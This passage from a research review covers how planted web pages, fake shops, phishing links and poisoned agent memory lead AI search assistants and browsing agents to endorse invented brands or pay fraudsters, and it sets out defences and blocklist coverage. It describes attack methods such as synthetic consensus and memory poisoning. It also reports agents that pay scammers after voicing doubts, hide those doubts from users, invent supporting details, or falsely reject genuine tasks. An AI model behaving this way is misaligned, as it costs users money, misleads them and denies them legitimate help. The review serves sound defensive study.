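On six open-weight models, changing only the top page caused a failure in 2% to 27% of cases, depending on the model. The same change to a page in any other position caused a failure in only about 1% to 4% of cases on average. The top page may matter so much because no other page supports the invented name. That would fit Chen and colleagues' finding that position hardly mattered once three sources agreed.

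Further pages added up quickly:

| Pages changed, out of ten | Most resistant model | Least resistant model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 27% |
| 2 | 7% | 49% |
| 3 | 16% | 64% |
| 5 | 27% | 78% |
| 10 | 44% | 100% |

These figures cover only phones, computers, home appliances and electronic accessories, where models know many real brands. These categories were the most resistant in the main test, which used 12 models and changed the top three pages for all 225 products. The average failure rate was 23% for phones and computers but 82% for restaurants. A single changed page might therefore do more harm on subjects the models know less about.

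To measure what the open-weight models already knew about brands, Luo and Chen asked them for recommendations without giving them any pages. The more the models agreed on which real brands to name in a category, the less often the invented brand succeeded in that category (a correlation of −0.65 across 15 categories). Such knowledge may also protect an established wallet, but it can't protect a new token.

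The models repeated the invented brand's name and also made up details about it. When asked about screen protectors, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that technical communities often recommended the brand and that it had survived repeated drop tests. Neither claim was in the altered pages. A reader might take these details as signs that the assistant had checked the product.

Ye and colleagues found that a single planted page had much more influence when the agent was free to keep searching. With the page fixed in fifth place, the agents recommended the invented product for 36% to 61% of questions, depending on the model and question set. In Luo and Chen's test, a page in fifth place had almost no effect.

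Two differences probably explain much of this. The planted page was written for the product from the start, whereas Luo and Chen had changed a name in an existing page. The planted page also appeared in fifth place again in general follow-up searches, and a search for the product's name found only pages the researchers had planted. An agent that tried to check the product this way therefore received more of the attacker's evidence.

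Adding pages raised the rates further. Six pages written separately for the same product got it recommended for 39% to 70% of questions. When a buying guide linked to supporting pages such as reviews and forum threads, the rate was 56% to 75%. In a separate test, the researchers made GPT-5.1 open the guide first. Adding links to the guide raised the rate from 77% to 89% on one set of questions and from 70% to 93% on another.

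The success rate also rose with the number of supporting pages. With GPT-5.1, on the smaller set of 64 questions, the linked pages succeeded for 45% of questions with one supporting page, 50% with three and 67% with six. Ye and colleagues didn't repeat their runs to measure random variation, and with so few questions, the rise from 45% to 50% could be noise.

### The same claim with better support

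The number of pages is only part of what makes a false claim convincing. Bi and colleagues kept that number constant and varied how well the pages seemed to support the claim. They built a searchable collection of 72,039 real pages and added 770 planted ones, five for each of 154 invented brands of products such as sunscreen, power banks and children's shoes.

They made three versions of the planted pages, with the same brands and the same false claims:

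- **Direct:** a page simply promotes the brand, much as a personal post might.
- **Camouflaged:** the claim appears within a plausible guide, ranking or review.
- **Corroborated:** several pages add ratings, certifications, test reports and customer feedback.

Ten agents answered 120 questions in Chinese with each version, and with clean pages for comparison. They could search and open pages for up to ten rounds. The main measure was the fooled rate:

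fooled rate = runs in which the agent saw the planted brand and endorsed it / runs in which the agent saw the planted brand

Any positive description in the final answer counts as an endorsement, including a weak one such as "worth considering".

The researchers ran each test twice, once with an ordinary prompt and once with a prompt that included a warning. In the warning, they told the agent that a high rank doesn't make a page credible and that results could include disguised advertising. They also told it to check unfamiliar brands against official and independent sources. The table shows results for six of the ten agents and the average for all ten.

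| Agent | Direct | Camouflaged | Corroborated | Direct, with warning | Camouflaged, with warning | Corroborated, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 29.7% | 38.6% | 51.6% | 17.2% | 19.6% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 33.3% | 47.6% | 46.8% | 33.3% | 49.2% | 42.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 37.5% | 32.3% | 35.9% | 10.9% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 26.6% | 45.2% | 31.7% | 25.0% | 24.6% | 23.4% |
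| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 35.9% | 37.7% | 43.8% | 18.8% | 30.6% | 37.5% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 59.4% | 63.8% | 65.1% | 54.7% | 51.7% | 46.8% |
| Average of all ten | 43% | 48% | 51% | 29% | 36% | 39% |

On average, better apparent support led to more endorsements, with or without the warning. Individual agents didn't always follow this pattern, and the differences between them are uncertain. Only 64 of the 120 questions had an invented brand attached, so each percentage is based on about 60 runs. A rate of 50% could be off by about 12 points in either direction by chance.

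The warning did make the agents check more, raising the share of runs with a check from about 2% to 17%. Bi and colleagues counted a check only if the agent searched for independent evidence about the brand and then opened a genuine page it hadn't seen before. The share of runs with a check was almost the same for all three versions of the planted pages, so a lack of checking doesn't explain why the corroborated version worked best. The agents seem to have had more trouble rejecting the corroborated claim after checking it.

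This measure probably misses some useful checks, because it would not count an agent that searched for independent evidence and found none. Finding none is the expected result for an invented brand and a good reason for doubt.

With the warning, agents accepted the brand and then found independent evidence in only 23 runs. They dropped the brand in about 82% of these runs with the direct version and 67% with the other two. The corroborated version had only three such runs, so this comparison is very weak.

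The two models tested both ways endorsed fewer planted brands when they could search in several steps and open pages themselves than when they had to answer from a single set of results. They weren't reliably better at explaining what was wrong with the evidence.

### What warnings and filters achieve

A warning is the easiest defence to add because it only requires a change to the prompt, but the results vary widely. Dong and colleagues found that a reminder about unreliable websites had little effect. Chen and colleagues wrote a longer prompt that ranked types of evidence, asked for two or three independent sources and described signs of prompt injection. It lowered the overall attack success rate from 31.4% to 24.6% on Gemini 3 Flash, from 20.1% to 12.9% on DeepSeek V4 Flash and from 17.4% to 6.1% on MiniMax M2.7.

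The longer prompt worked better against some attacks than others. On Gemini 3 Flash, the success rate of hidden pseudo-facts fell from 18% to zero, and that of synthetic consensus fell from 73% to 55%. The citation chain's success rate rose from 66% to 68%, a difference of one case. An instruction to look for several sources may help little when one person has written all of them.

Luo and Chen tested a warning that told models to be cautious about unfamiliar brands and to give more weight to claims supported by several sources. The warning raised the failure rate by 10.5 points across 12 models. Among the six closed models, which are available only through their makers' services, the rate rose by 24 points on average, and by 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It fell slightly for the open-weight models.

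Luo and Chen suggest that the warning drew the models' attention to a name they would otherwise have ignored. The instruction about support from several sources may also have backfired, because the invented brand was in the top three pages and by that standard looked better supported than many real brands. These models couldn't search for anything else, unlike the agents that Bi and colleagues warned.

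The software around a model can affect an attack's success rate as much as a warning can. Chen and colleagues ran three models inside OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, with nearly all its default settings. The success rate of forged authority then rose from 27% to 59% on Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 23% to 11% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers didn't identify which part of OpenClaw caused these changes. A safety result for a model may therefore not apply to a product built on it.

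In tests by Dong and colleagues, filtering pages before the model read them worked better than a reminder. They asked GPT-4.1-mini to flag unreliable pages and removed them. It caught 44% of the planted pages, and attack success fell by roughly half. The same model had repeated the claims in most of these pages when asked to answer the question. A separate checking step may help because the model then only has to judge the source.

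Luo and Chen tried three other methods:

- **Keep only brands the model could have named without any pages.** This removed 95% of the fake recommendations and 68% of the legitimate ones. It would also block an honest new wallet.
- **Keep only brands that appear in at least four of the ten pages.** This removed 90% of the fakes and 63% of the legitimate recommendations. The attack had altered three pages, so a fraudster with one more might have passed.
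- **Put professionally edited pages first and user-written pages last.** This lowered the failure rate on the open-weight models from 50% to 42% without discarding any recommendations. It corrected 219 failures but caused 106 new ones, partly because some of the altered pages were on edited or commercial sites and moved up.

Asking a model to review its own answer looks like a weak safeguard too. On the consumer technology questions, the models rated the credibility of their own successfully manipulated answers at 0.61 out of 1 on average. An outside model that didn't know about the attack rated the same answers 0.30.

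In the test by Bi and colleagues, the warning also added 1.8 searches or page visits per question. It increased the use of tokens, the small pieces of text that providers usually charge for, by 24.5% on average. Claude Opus 4.8's use rose by 52%, from about 23,300 to 35,400 tokens per question.

All ten agents also gave slightly less useful answers to questions with planted pages, with scores falling by between 0.01 and 0.27 points on a scale from 0 to 2. Claude Opus 4.8's score fell the most. This trade-off seems reasonable when a mistake could lose the user a lot of money, though perhaps not for every question about everyday purchases. GLM-4.7-Flash had both drawbacks and still endorsed the planted brand in about half of its runs.

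### Whether explicit reasoning helps

Many models can write out intermediate steps before they answer. Bi and colleagues switched this reasoning on and off for two models, and both were fooled less often with it on. Without the warning, reasoning lowered the fooled rate from 48% to 38% for Kimi K3 and from 50% to 34% for Qwen3.8-27B. With the warning, reasoning lowered the rates by a further 9 and 20 points, respectively.

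Luo and Chen got the opposite result in a similar comparison. Reasoning raised the failure rate by 18 points for Qwen3.5-9B and 9 points for GLM-4.6V-Flash. Both models are smaller and had only the ten pages to work from. An agent that becomes suspicious while reasoning can look for more evidence, but these models could only reason further about pages that already favoured the invented brand.

The length of the reasoning may also matter. When the open-weight models detected the invented brand and rejected it, their reasoning was about six times as long as when they recommended it. This is a correlation, so forcing a model to write more might not help. Together, the two studies suggest that reasoning helps most when the model can act on doubts raised in that reasoning.

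### Why strong models look safe in one test and weak in another

Claude Sonnet 4.6 never endorsed the attacker's target in the test by Chen and colleagues. Claude Opus 4.8 endorsed planted brands in 30% to 52% of runs without the warning in the test by Bi and colleagues. The difference between the models is probably not the main reason for this gap, because Claude Sonnet 4.6 also recommended the invented brand for 49.8% of products in the main test by Luo and Chen.

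It also failed in an example that Bi and colleagues describe. The user asked which of three children's shoe brands to choose, two of which were invented. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written the planted pages for the experiment, reported that it had found reliable information only about the invented brands. It declined to assess the third brand and told the user to choose between the fakes according to the child's age.

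The studies' different denominators explain little of the gap between their results. Bi and colleagues leave out runs in which the agent never saw the planted brand, while Chen and colleagues count every attack. But Chen and colleagues made the first search return the planted pages, so almost every run must have included them. Averaging in the three weak attacks has a larger effect. Synthetic consensus and the citation chain succeeded in 31% of cases on average, more than twice the 13.4% for all six attacks. Averaging doesn't explain Claude Sonnet 4.6's result, which was zero for each attack.

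Both studies count a hedged recommendation as an endorsement. However, Chen and colleagues looked for one target in each answer, while Bi and colleagues counted an endorsement of any invented brand connected with the question. Half of their questions asked the agent to verify a claim, such as whether a brand was reliable. For those questions, a favourable description would count even if the agent hadn't chosen the brand over rivals.

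The questions probably matter more. Chen and colleagues asked about a need, such as supplements for type 2 diabetes, so the invented product had to compete with real ones. In all three examples that Bi and colleagues describe, the user names an invented brand, which creates a data void where the planted pages are the only direct evidence.

Changing the kind of planted text can even reverse the models' ranking. Four models appear in both tests below. The last two columns show results for the set of 75 products that Luo and Chen used to compare methods.

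| Model | Three invented sources agree (Chen and colleagues) | Three invented articles (Luo and Chen) | Brand name changed in three real pages (Luo and Chen) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 24% | 47% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9% | 85% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 52% | 99% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% | 56% | 19% |

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the safest of the four models against pages written entirely to promote a product, but one of the weakest when only a name had been changed on an otherwise genuine page. It may be good at recognising promotional writing, which the genuine page doesn't contain. Gemini 3 Flash showed the reverse pattern. DeepSeek V4 Pro did far better in the first test than in the second, perhaps because the first test let it run its usual follow-up searches.

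A good score in one test is weak evidence of general resistance. GPT-5.4-mini failed only twice in the main test by Chen and colleagues but did badly in their separate test of recommending software to install. The scores also can't be assumed to hold for newer models without testing. The most recent models in these studies date from about the summer of 2026 and include Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Kimi K3.

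The best comparison for cryptocurrency fraud depends on what the user asks. A request for a good wallet resembles Chen and colleagues' questions, because well-known products compete for the recommendation. A question about whether a newly launched token is safe is closer to Bi and colleagues' examples.

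## Agents that buy, install and pay, 2024–2026

In the tests described so far, a fooled model wrote a bad answer, but a person still had to act on it. A browsing agent can act on it directly. In the invented example near the start, 10% of users followed the bad advice, which led to 300 losses per million questions. If an agent carries out everything it endorses, the share of bad advice followed rises to 100% and the losses to 3,000 per million, with the same search results and model.

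Users who never see a site also can't notice that its address is misspelled. Crypto payments are irreversible, so a check is useful only before the agent pays.

### When the answer is an install command

Chen and colleagues followed their product test with a smaller test of skills, add-ons that let an agent do new jobs such as running payroll or trading. A malicious skill could misuse whatever access the user has given the agent. The researchers invented skills for OpenClaw, Hermes Agent and Anthropic's skill system, and promoted each through synthetic consensus. GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of the 18 fabricated skills, GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted none.

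GPT-5.4-mini was one of the safest models in the product test, perhaps because it relied on brands it knew from training. That knowledge helps little with add-ons for a new program. On OpenClaw, the model also accepted the fabricated skill in all 16 cases that used other attacks, including four with text hidden from human readers.

The test stopped at the written answer, so it doesn't show that an agent would have installed anything. But in each of ten OpenClaw cases with synthetic consensus, GPT-5.4-mini gave the exact installation command, and an agent with permission to run commands would only have to run it.

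Claude's perfect score is less impressive given its results without an attack. When the researchers gave it genuine search results for the same ten OpenClaw tasks, it never produced a useful answer. In eight cases it made a false rejection, dismissing something genuine as fake or unsafe. GPT-5.4-mini gave a useful answer in all ten tasks.

The researchers then made four of the tasks read-only, for example asking for a summary of flight prices instead of a booking. Claude's false rejections disappeared, but three of its four answers still didn't help the user. Claude also made no false rejections in three clean tests on Hermes Agent or in eight on ordinary developer tools. The problem may be specific to OpenClaw, but these samples are very small.

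### What a false rejection costs

An agent that refuses everything can't lose money to a fraudster, so a test has to count both kinds of error. Suppose that a share p of the add-ons an agent considers are fraudulent. Accepting a fraudulent one costs the user L, and refusing a genuine one costs them B in lost benefit. Refusing is the better choice when:

p × L > (1 − p) × B

If a genuine add-on is worth $20 to the user and a fraudulent one would steal $2,000, the agent should refuse once the probability of fraud exceeds about 1%. If the add-on can only read prices and a mistake would cost $20, the threshold is 50%. Claude's greater caution about bookings fits this reasoning. Its rejection of OpenClaw fits less well, because the genuine search results should have lowered its estimate of the probability of fraud.

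False rejections can also do harm later, because users who see many false warnings may start to ignore them.

### Agents on fake shops and phishing pages

*Scamlexity*, a 2025 report by Guardio, which sells scam protection, describes a test of Comet, Perplexity's browser with a built-in agent. Researchers used an AI website builder to make a fake Walmart shop, opened it in Comet and told the agent to buy an Apple Watch. In some runs, Comet filled in the saved address and card details and completed the order without asking. In others, it refused or left the user to finish the purchase.

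Guardio also sent Comet a fake Wells Fargo email that linked to a real phishing page. Comet opened the page and prompted the user to log in. The user still had to enter the password, but hadn't seen that the email came from an ordinary ProtonMail account. Guardio doesn't report how many times it ran either test, so its examples show that these failures can happen but not how often.

In a much larger test in November 2026, Wu, Liu and colleagues (*ScamWorld*, 2026) rebuilt 363 reported scam sites on their own computers, where agents could use them without paying a real criminal. They gave agents based on six models ordinary tasks, such as buying a product or booking a rental, and counted a failure when the agent took the final step, such as making the payment. Failure rates ranged from 11% for GPT-5.6 Luna to 35% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. All six models completed at least 94% of tasks on 53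 legitimate sites, so the models with lower failure rates weren't simply refusing to act.

Agents went ahead with 28% of scams that requested a payment but only 2% of those that requested login credentials, card details or wallet access. On 18 sites that requested a seed phrase or approval to move tokens, four of the models never complied and the other two complied about 6% of the time.

Investment fraud succeeded much more often, 34% of the time on average. One site promised a return of 8,000% after 450 days and showed a fabricated endorsement from Elon Musk, yet five of the six models deposited the user's $200. The models seem less likely to reveal a seed phrase than to make a deposit, so a crypto fraudster might do better with a fake investment platform than with a fake wallet page.

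In 45% of the failures, the agent mentioned a specific risk before going ahead. One questioned a deposit to a private owner through Zelle, an American bank transfer service, then sent the $150. The site had stated that the deposit wouldn't count towards the rent. Agents that expressed concern usually gave the user's request as their reason for continuing, and some treated a spending limit as approval for unexpected fees.

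When the researchers asked directly whether each site was legitimate, the same models identified 97% of the scams, including 95% of those that had previously fooled them. Adding one sentence to the user's request, warning that some sites may be scams, lowered the failure rate across the three models tested by 24 percentage points overall, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. The completion rate on legitimate sites fell by 3 points.

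That is a much better result than most warnings achieved against planted evidence, probably because Wu and colleagues made sure every scam site displayed a decisive sign of fraud before the final step. They had to add this sign themselves to about half the sites, often because the original fraud became apparent only after payment. A warning can make an agent take visible evidence seriously, but it doesn't help when a well-made copy of a shop shows none.

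Telling the agents that their crypto payments were real and irreversible barely helped. It turned 77 failures into detections, but also 61 detections into failures.

Agents did much worse when the main clue that a page was unauthorised was its web address. *CredLeakBench* (Ahmed, Fioresi and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models passwords and personal data for 15 fictional services, then asked them to log in at links the user supplied. The models sent information to unauthorised pages in 20% to 77% of cases. They mostly treated the user's link as approved and didn't check it.

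In another version, the agents managed an inbox and nobody asked them to log in. Claude Opus 4.8's leak rate fell from 31% to 2%, but the share of genuine requests it failed to complete rose from 7% to 88%. Ahmed and colleagues score agents by averaging the share of phishing cases without a leak and the share of genuine requests completed. Opus scored 81% in the first version and 55% in the second, 5 points above what an agent would score by refusing everything.

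If an email about a real bill contains a phishing link, a good assistant would avoid the fake page and still deal with the bill, for example by logging in through an address the user has already saved. In tests where the agent's records contained the correct address or domain, the most successful model, GPT-5-mini, logged in safely in 28% of cases. Opus never leaked anything, but it never completed the login either and usually referred the problem back to the user.

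### Whether people do better

Wu and colleagues didn't test people on their scam sites. The closest comparisons involve dark patterns, interface designs that push users into choices they might not want, such as a data-sharing box that is already ticked.

In *DECEPTICON* (2025), dark patterns worked on 200 human participants in 31% to 33% of attempts and on agents in over 70%. They worked better on larger models and on models that reasoned more. *SusBench* (2025), by contrast, found little difference between people and agents. Its 29 human participants avoided 67.5% of the dark patterns, and its five agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%.

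People failed about a third of the time in both studies, so the results differ mainly in how often the agents failed. This may be because the studies used different agents and sites. Neither study shows how people and agents compare on fraud, where the page can look entirely normal and a person might rely on having used the real site before.

### Poisoned code and false memories

A coding assistant can pass on a fraud without visiting a shop or login page. The fake Solana service that Netcraft described was an application programming interface (API), a service that other programs call. Programs that used it sent transactions to the attacker's wallet. The operators hid the API inside a trading bot.

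Victims who copied the code into their own public projects may have made the fraud more convincing. Because they acted separately, another developer or coding assistant could take their copies as a sign that the service was trustworthy, even though all the code came from the same attacker. Netcraft warns that such projects could also enter the training data of future models, but doesn't show that any have.

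When an agent writes and runs code itself, a programmer may have no chance to inspect the code first. In the earlier experiment with a fictional trading platform, all eight models copied code that gave away private keys, which suggests that the agent's own judgement is a weak substitute for a programmer's inspection.

Some trading agents hold a crypto wallet and keep a memory of past conversations. Researchers at Princeton University showed in 2025 that attackers can also steal money by tampering with this memory. The attacker plants a false record in it, for example an instruction to send payments to a certain address. When a user later asks for an ordinary transfer, the agent retrieves the record as part of its own history and sends the money to the attacker.

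The user's request is genuine, and there may be no suspicious page to detect at the time of payment, so better search results wouldn't prevent the fraud. Keeping payment addresses in a separate list that conversations can't change would address the problem more directly.

### Asking the user first

Browsing agents already commonly ask users to confirm actions. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asks before taking actions with real-world consequences, requires active supervision on sensitive sites and declines some high-risk tasks. Perplexity and Anthropic have both identified approval fatigue as a weakness of such systems, meaning that people who see many prompts start to approve them without reading them.

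Some evidence suggests that supervision helps. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) had 22 people complete some tasks alone and supervise recordings of Operator on others. Supervisors avoided dark patterns more often than people working alone in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. For pre-ticked boxes, avoidance rose from 33% to 80%. But each rate comes from only about 11 people, and supervisors tended to look only at the options Operator had chosen.

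Yan (2026) tested how much people let through in a larger experiment, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised 18 simulated agent actions, seven of which went beyond the assigned task. One group reviewed each action individually. Another first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending, sending, deleting and reading private information.

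The group with rules blocked 20 percentage points less of the unwanted activity than the group that reviewed every action individually. They had set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", then often said yes when asked. Of the 148 unwanted actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. Judging by these figures, even the group that reviewed every action let through roughly 40% of the unwanted ones. The test didn't involve fraud, where a convincing page might make people more willing to approve.

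The wording of the approval prompt probably matters too. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) covers 290 reports of incidents with agents that handle files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt was uninformative, often because it showed a command without explaining its effect. A payment prompt would have the same fault if it asked the user to approve a smart contract call without naming the recipient and the amount.

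Agents' visible messages can also leave out concerns that appear in their reasoning. Wu and colleagues found this in 164 of 220 failures where an agent had raised a specific concern. Including the concern in a confirmation prompt would give the user a better reason to stop.

Confirming an agent's work more often does not necessarily slow a task down. In *When Should Users Check?* (2025), 48 participants finished about 14% faster when they could confirm the work at intermediate steps, and 81% preferred doing so. The experiment did not measure resistance to fraud.

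### Approved payees, limits and other payment checks

An approved-payee list lets an agent pay only recipients the user has already accepted. The closest measured equivalent is a login test in which Ahmed and colleagues gave agents each service's official domain and told them to compare it with the page's domain before entering a password. The table shows how often the models leaked information and how often they failed to complete a genuine login.

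| Model | Leaks, no guidance | Leaks, with domain check | Genuine logins missed, no guidance | Genuine logins missed, with domain check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 47% | 12% | 19% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 31% | 13% | 26% | 1% |
| GPT-5-mini | 72% | 22% | 25% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 83% | 20% | 14% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 64% | 25% | 0% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 87% | 55% | 3% | 0% |
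| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% | 72% | 5% | 16% |

Five of the seven models improved on both safety and usefulness, so this check avoids much of the usual trade-off between them. One in eight unsafe pages used the correct domain without encryption, which comparing domain names can't detect. Claude Sonnet 5's remaining leak rate was also one in eight, so those pages may account for nearly all of it.

The agents could still ignore this instruction. A wallet that blocked payments to any address outside an approved list would enforce it, but the experiment didn't test one. Such a list also does little to protect a first payment, because somebody has to decide whether to add the new address. If the user copies that address from a poisoned answer and adds it, the wallet will allow payments to the fraudster.

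Spending limits cap the size of a loss, provided that the wallet or card enforces them. They don't prevent the fraud, and an agent with a $200 limit could still have put $200 into the scheme with the fabricated Musk endorsement. If the limit applies only to each payment, a fraudster could also collect several smaller payments. Wu and colleagues tested budgets only as part of the user's instructions and found no clear link between an explicit budget and whether an agent continued after raising a concern. The effect of enforced limits on fraud against agents is therefore still inferred from how the limits work rather than measured.

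Transaction simulation shows what any payment would take out of the wallet and what would arrive in return, before real money moves. HoneyCheck does this for token trades, but its measured results cover only trap tokens, and none of the agent tests described here included a simulation. Simulation should help against a drainer, whose transaction would empty the wallet. It would help much less with an ordinary transfer to the wrong person, because it would correctly show the payment the agent intended to make.

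Payment protocols for agents add checks on the merchant and on the user's permission. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, uses digitally signed records of what the user authorised and what the agent is about to buy. Software could compare the two and stop a payment if a site had added a fee. None of these tests measured the protocol's effect on fraud. A fraudulent shop can sign an accurate record of its own offer, so someone still has to verify that the merchant is the company it claims to be.

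## Checking who a source is: blocklists, registries and signatures, 2024–2026

Before an assistant sends a user or a payment to an address, it can look the address up on a blocklist, inspect the page, compare the address with a register of official ones, or check a digital signature on the content. Researchers have studied blocklists far more than the other three checks, and have found that blocklists miss most frauds when they first appear.

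### How much blocklists catch, and how soon

Google Safe Browsing provides the warnings about malicious sites in Chrome, Safari and Firefox, and Microsoft's SmartScreen does the same in Edge. In *ReDence*, Kaur, Horáček and colleagues (2026) tested both in October 2026, along with browser extensions from Malwarebytes and Norton. To find new scams, they ran their own detector on a public log of newly issued certificates, the files that let websites offer encrypted connections. Over four weeks, the detector examined 552,809 working sites and flagged 4,054, and the researchers confirmed 4,042 as scams. They then opened each scam site with all four tools and kept checking for a week.

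| Tool | Scams flagged at first | Scams flagged within seven days |
|---|---|---|
| Google Safe Browsing | 16.3% | 33.0% |
| Microsoft SmartScreen | 15.2% | 31.3% |
| Malwarebytes Browser Guard | 16.0% | 38.4% |
| Norton Safe Web | 20.1% | 46.1% |

Together, the four tools initially flagged 27.5% of the scams. The researchers reported every site to all four services as soon as they found it, which probably improved the seven-day figures. The services confirmed that these reports had helped in 412 cases. *PhishLang* (2024) describes a similar rise in coverage after its researchers reported phishing sites.

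Coverage depended heavily on the type of fraud. Initially, 61.2% of the sites that tried to steal login details were flagged by at least one tool, compared with only 17.4% of the others. Safe Browsing initially flagged 44% of the sites that impersonated banks or card companies and 13% of the investment scams. A week later it had flagged 29% of the investment scams, with a median delay of about 78 hours. Blocklists therefore give little early help against fake investment schemes, which often fooled browsing agents in the tests by Wu and colleagues.

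Fake crypto wallets also get past blocklists. In *CtPhishCapture*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found 5,138 websites that imitated wallets between June and December 2024. At detection, only 17% had already appeared in the sources they checked, which included the scam database Chainabuse and VirusTotal, which combines the verdicts of many security tools. About 70% of the sites had gone offline within two weeks of detection, so a list that takes weeks to catch up is of little use.

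Some domains disappear even faster. *DarkDNS* (2024) covers 42,358 domains that were registered and deleted between the regular snapshots of registered names. Blocklists flagged only 5% of them, and 94% of those flags came after the domain had been deleted. Some of these domains may have been harmless, but two large registrars told the researchers that most were probably malicious. Blocklists can also lag well behind one another. *Registration, Detection, and Deregistration* (2025) reports that the blocklist Phishing.Database added domains a median of 64 days after the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, detected them.

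Wallet software can check a payment's destination against a similar list of blockchain addresses. *WalletProbe* (2025) reports that 29 wallet extensions gave no warning about payments to known phishing addresses. Ten others could recognise some of these addresses, but seven of the ten caught only 8.56% on average and missed every address flagged in the previous two months. Some wallet makers now share information to close such gaps. In October 2025, Security Alliance (SEAL) described supplying its database of scam websites to wallet companies, but gave no figures for how many frauds this stops.

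A blocklist also looks for particular kinds of harm. *MemeChain* (2026) checked 21,113 possible websites for meme coins, which are tokens based on jokes or internet trends. Safe Browsing flagged nine and the crypto security service ChainPatrol flagged eight. These services mainly look for phishing, and a site can describe a token accurately even if its creators plan to abandon it, so these counts aren't detection rates. But ChainPatrol flagged the site of one scam, Bitcoin Dogs, and missed Memeinator, another documented scam by the same team. An assistant shouldn't present a clean result as evidence that a token is safe to buy.

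The most encouraging field result comes from Baidu, which stopped indexing the fake wallet sites that CtPhishCapture found. User complaints about this kind of fraud then fell from an average of 20.55 a week to 3.55. There was no comparison group, and complaints reached 108 in the worst week, so part of the fall may reflect the end of an unusually bad period. Still, removing sites from the index blocks retrieval, the first step towards a loss, so an assistant that draws on the same index won't receive those pages and can't endorse them.

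### Why old and reputable hosts pass

Domain reputation systems try to judge addresses that nobody has reported yet, using signs such as a domain's age, popularity and hosting. Age is of some use. *A Longitudinal Study of Recently Observed Malicious Domains* (Mashood and Nabeel, 2026) covers 1.52 million domains that at least five security tools had flagged between January and May 2026. Among those that attackers appeared to have registered themselves, the median age at first detection was 60 days. A rule against domains younger than 60 days would therefore miss about half of them.

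Another 10.7% of the malicious domains were at least three years old or had a high popularity rank. Mashood and Nabeel treated these as hacked legitimate sites, though they acknowledged that some attackers may have registered a domain and waited for it to age. Either way, an age score would rate the domains as safe.

Blocking every new domain would also harm many honest sites. The consulting firm Interisle estimates that malicious actors bought at least 10%, and perhaps nearly 20%, of the new domains registered in 2025 under general-purpose endings such as .com.

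Blocking servers by IP address works no better. Mashood and Nabeel found two IP addresses that each served more than 230,000 malicious domains. Both belong to Cloudflare, which relays traffic for a huge number of legitimate sites, so blocking them would cut off many honest businesses.

A page on a free website builder has an address such as name.host.com, but registration records cover only host.com, so a new phishing page can appear as old as its host. *A Large-Scale Analysis of Phishing Websites Hosted on Free Web Hosting Domains* (Saha Roy, Karanjit and Nilizadeh, 2022) found a median domain age of 13.7 years for 4,656 phishing pages on such services, compared with 71 days for the same number of phishing pages on their own domains. The free pages also shared the host's certificate, so a fake on Google Sites could have the same certificate as YouTube.

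Safe Browsing eventually flagged 18.4% of the phishing pages on free hosts, compared with 74.2% of those on their own domains. Its median response time was six hours for the free pages and 51 minutes for the others. These figures date from 2022 and 2023, but phishers still use free hosts. The Cybercrime Information Center's *Phishing Landscape Studies* report over 450,000 phishing names at subdomain providers in the year to April 2024, or 24% of all phishing. Strutt and Piscitello (2026) report in *Phishing Landscape 2026* that the number fell in the next annual study and then rose again. They add that companies often trust everything under a host's main domain, such as Cloudflare's pages.dev.

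These pages share a certificate, so they don't appear separately in the certificate log that Kaur and colleagues searched for scams. The study's coverage figures therefore probably include few pages like FreeDrain's lures.

Many lure pages also contain nothing obviously malicious. Saha Roy and colleagues found that 539 pages on Google Sites, about 24% of the phishing pages there, had just a button that led to a phishing page on another domain. A checker has to follow the link to catch these. Planted PDFs can also escape detection. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) reports that Safe Browsing listed only 0.4% of the addresses studied and apparently took no action against files on well-known hosts. It may also miss PDFs on hacked university sites that give fake airline phone numbers, and a list of web addresses can't flag the numbers themselves.

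Following a link may not expose a scam if the site recognises the checker. *An Analysis of Architectural and Operational Dynamics of Phishkits in the Wild* (2026) describes ready-made phishing kits, most of which contained lists of network addresses belonging to research and security organisations. Of the fake wallet sites that Jiang and colleagues found, 22.1% sent desktop visitors to the real wallet's app store page and offered the fake app only to phone users. An assistant that fetched such a site as a desktop visitor could accurately report that it led to Google Play. The user could then open the same link on a phone and install the fake app.

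### Checking links inside the assistant

An assistant can also inspect the links in its draft answer before the user sees them. Luo and colleagues built a defence of this kind around GPT-4.1. It works as follows:

1. The model reads the question and the draft answer, looks for six kinds of danger, such as phishing, malware and scams, and adds warnings or safer alternatives.
2. It sends each cited link to a separate detector.
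3. If a site calls itself official but looks suspicious, the model uses the detector to check that claim.
4. It combines the results into a revised answer and lists the links it considers safe.

The researchers tried three detectors. The simplest applies a machine-learning method called XGBoost to 15 features, such as the length of the address and the age of the domain. PhishLLM checks whether a page that asks for login details belongs to the brand it displays. The researchers' own detector, HtmlLLM, gives GPT-4.1 the page's address and code, with instructions to treat a well-known brand on free hosting as a strong warning sign, especially if the page offers a login or a download.

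The researchers tested the defence on 46 answers that had cited a malicious site without a warning, and counted it as successful when the revised answer included a warning. They also tested each detector alone on 204 links, 83 malicious and 121 harmless.

| Method | Answers corrected, out of 46 | Malicious links caught, out of 83 | Harmless links wrongly flagged, out of 121 |
|---|---|---|---|
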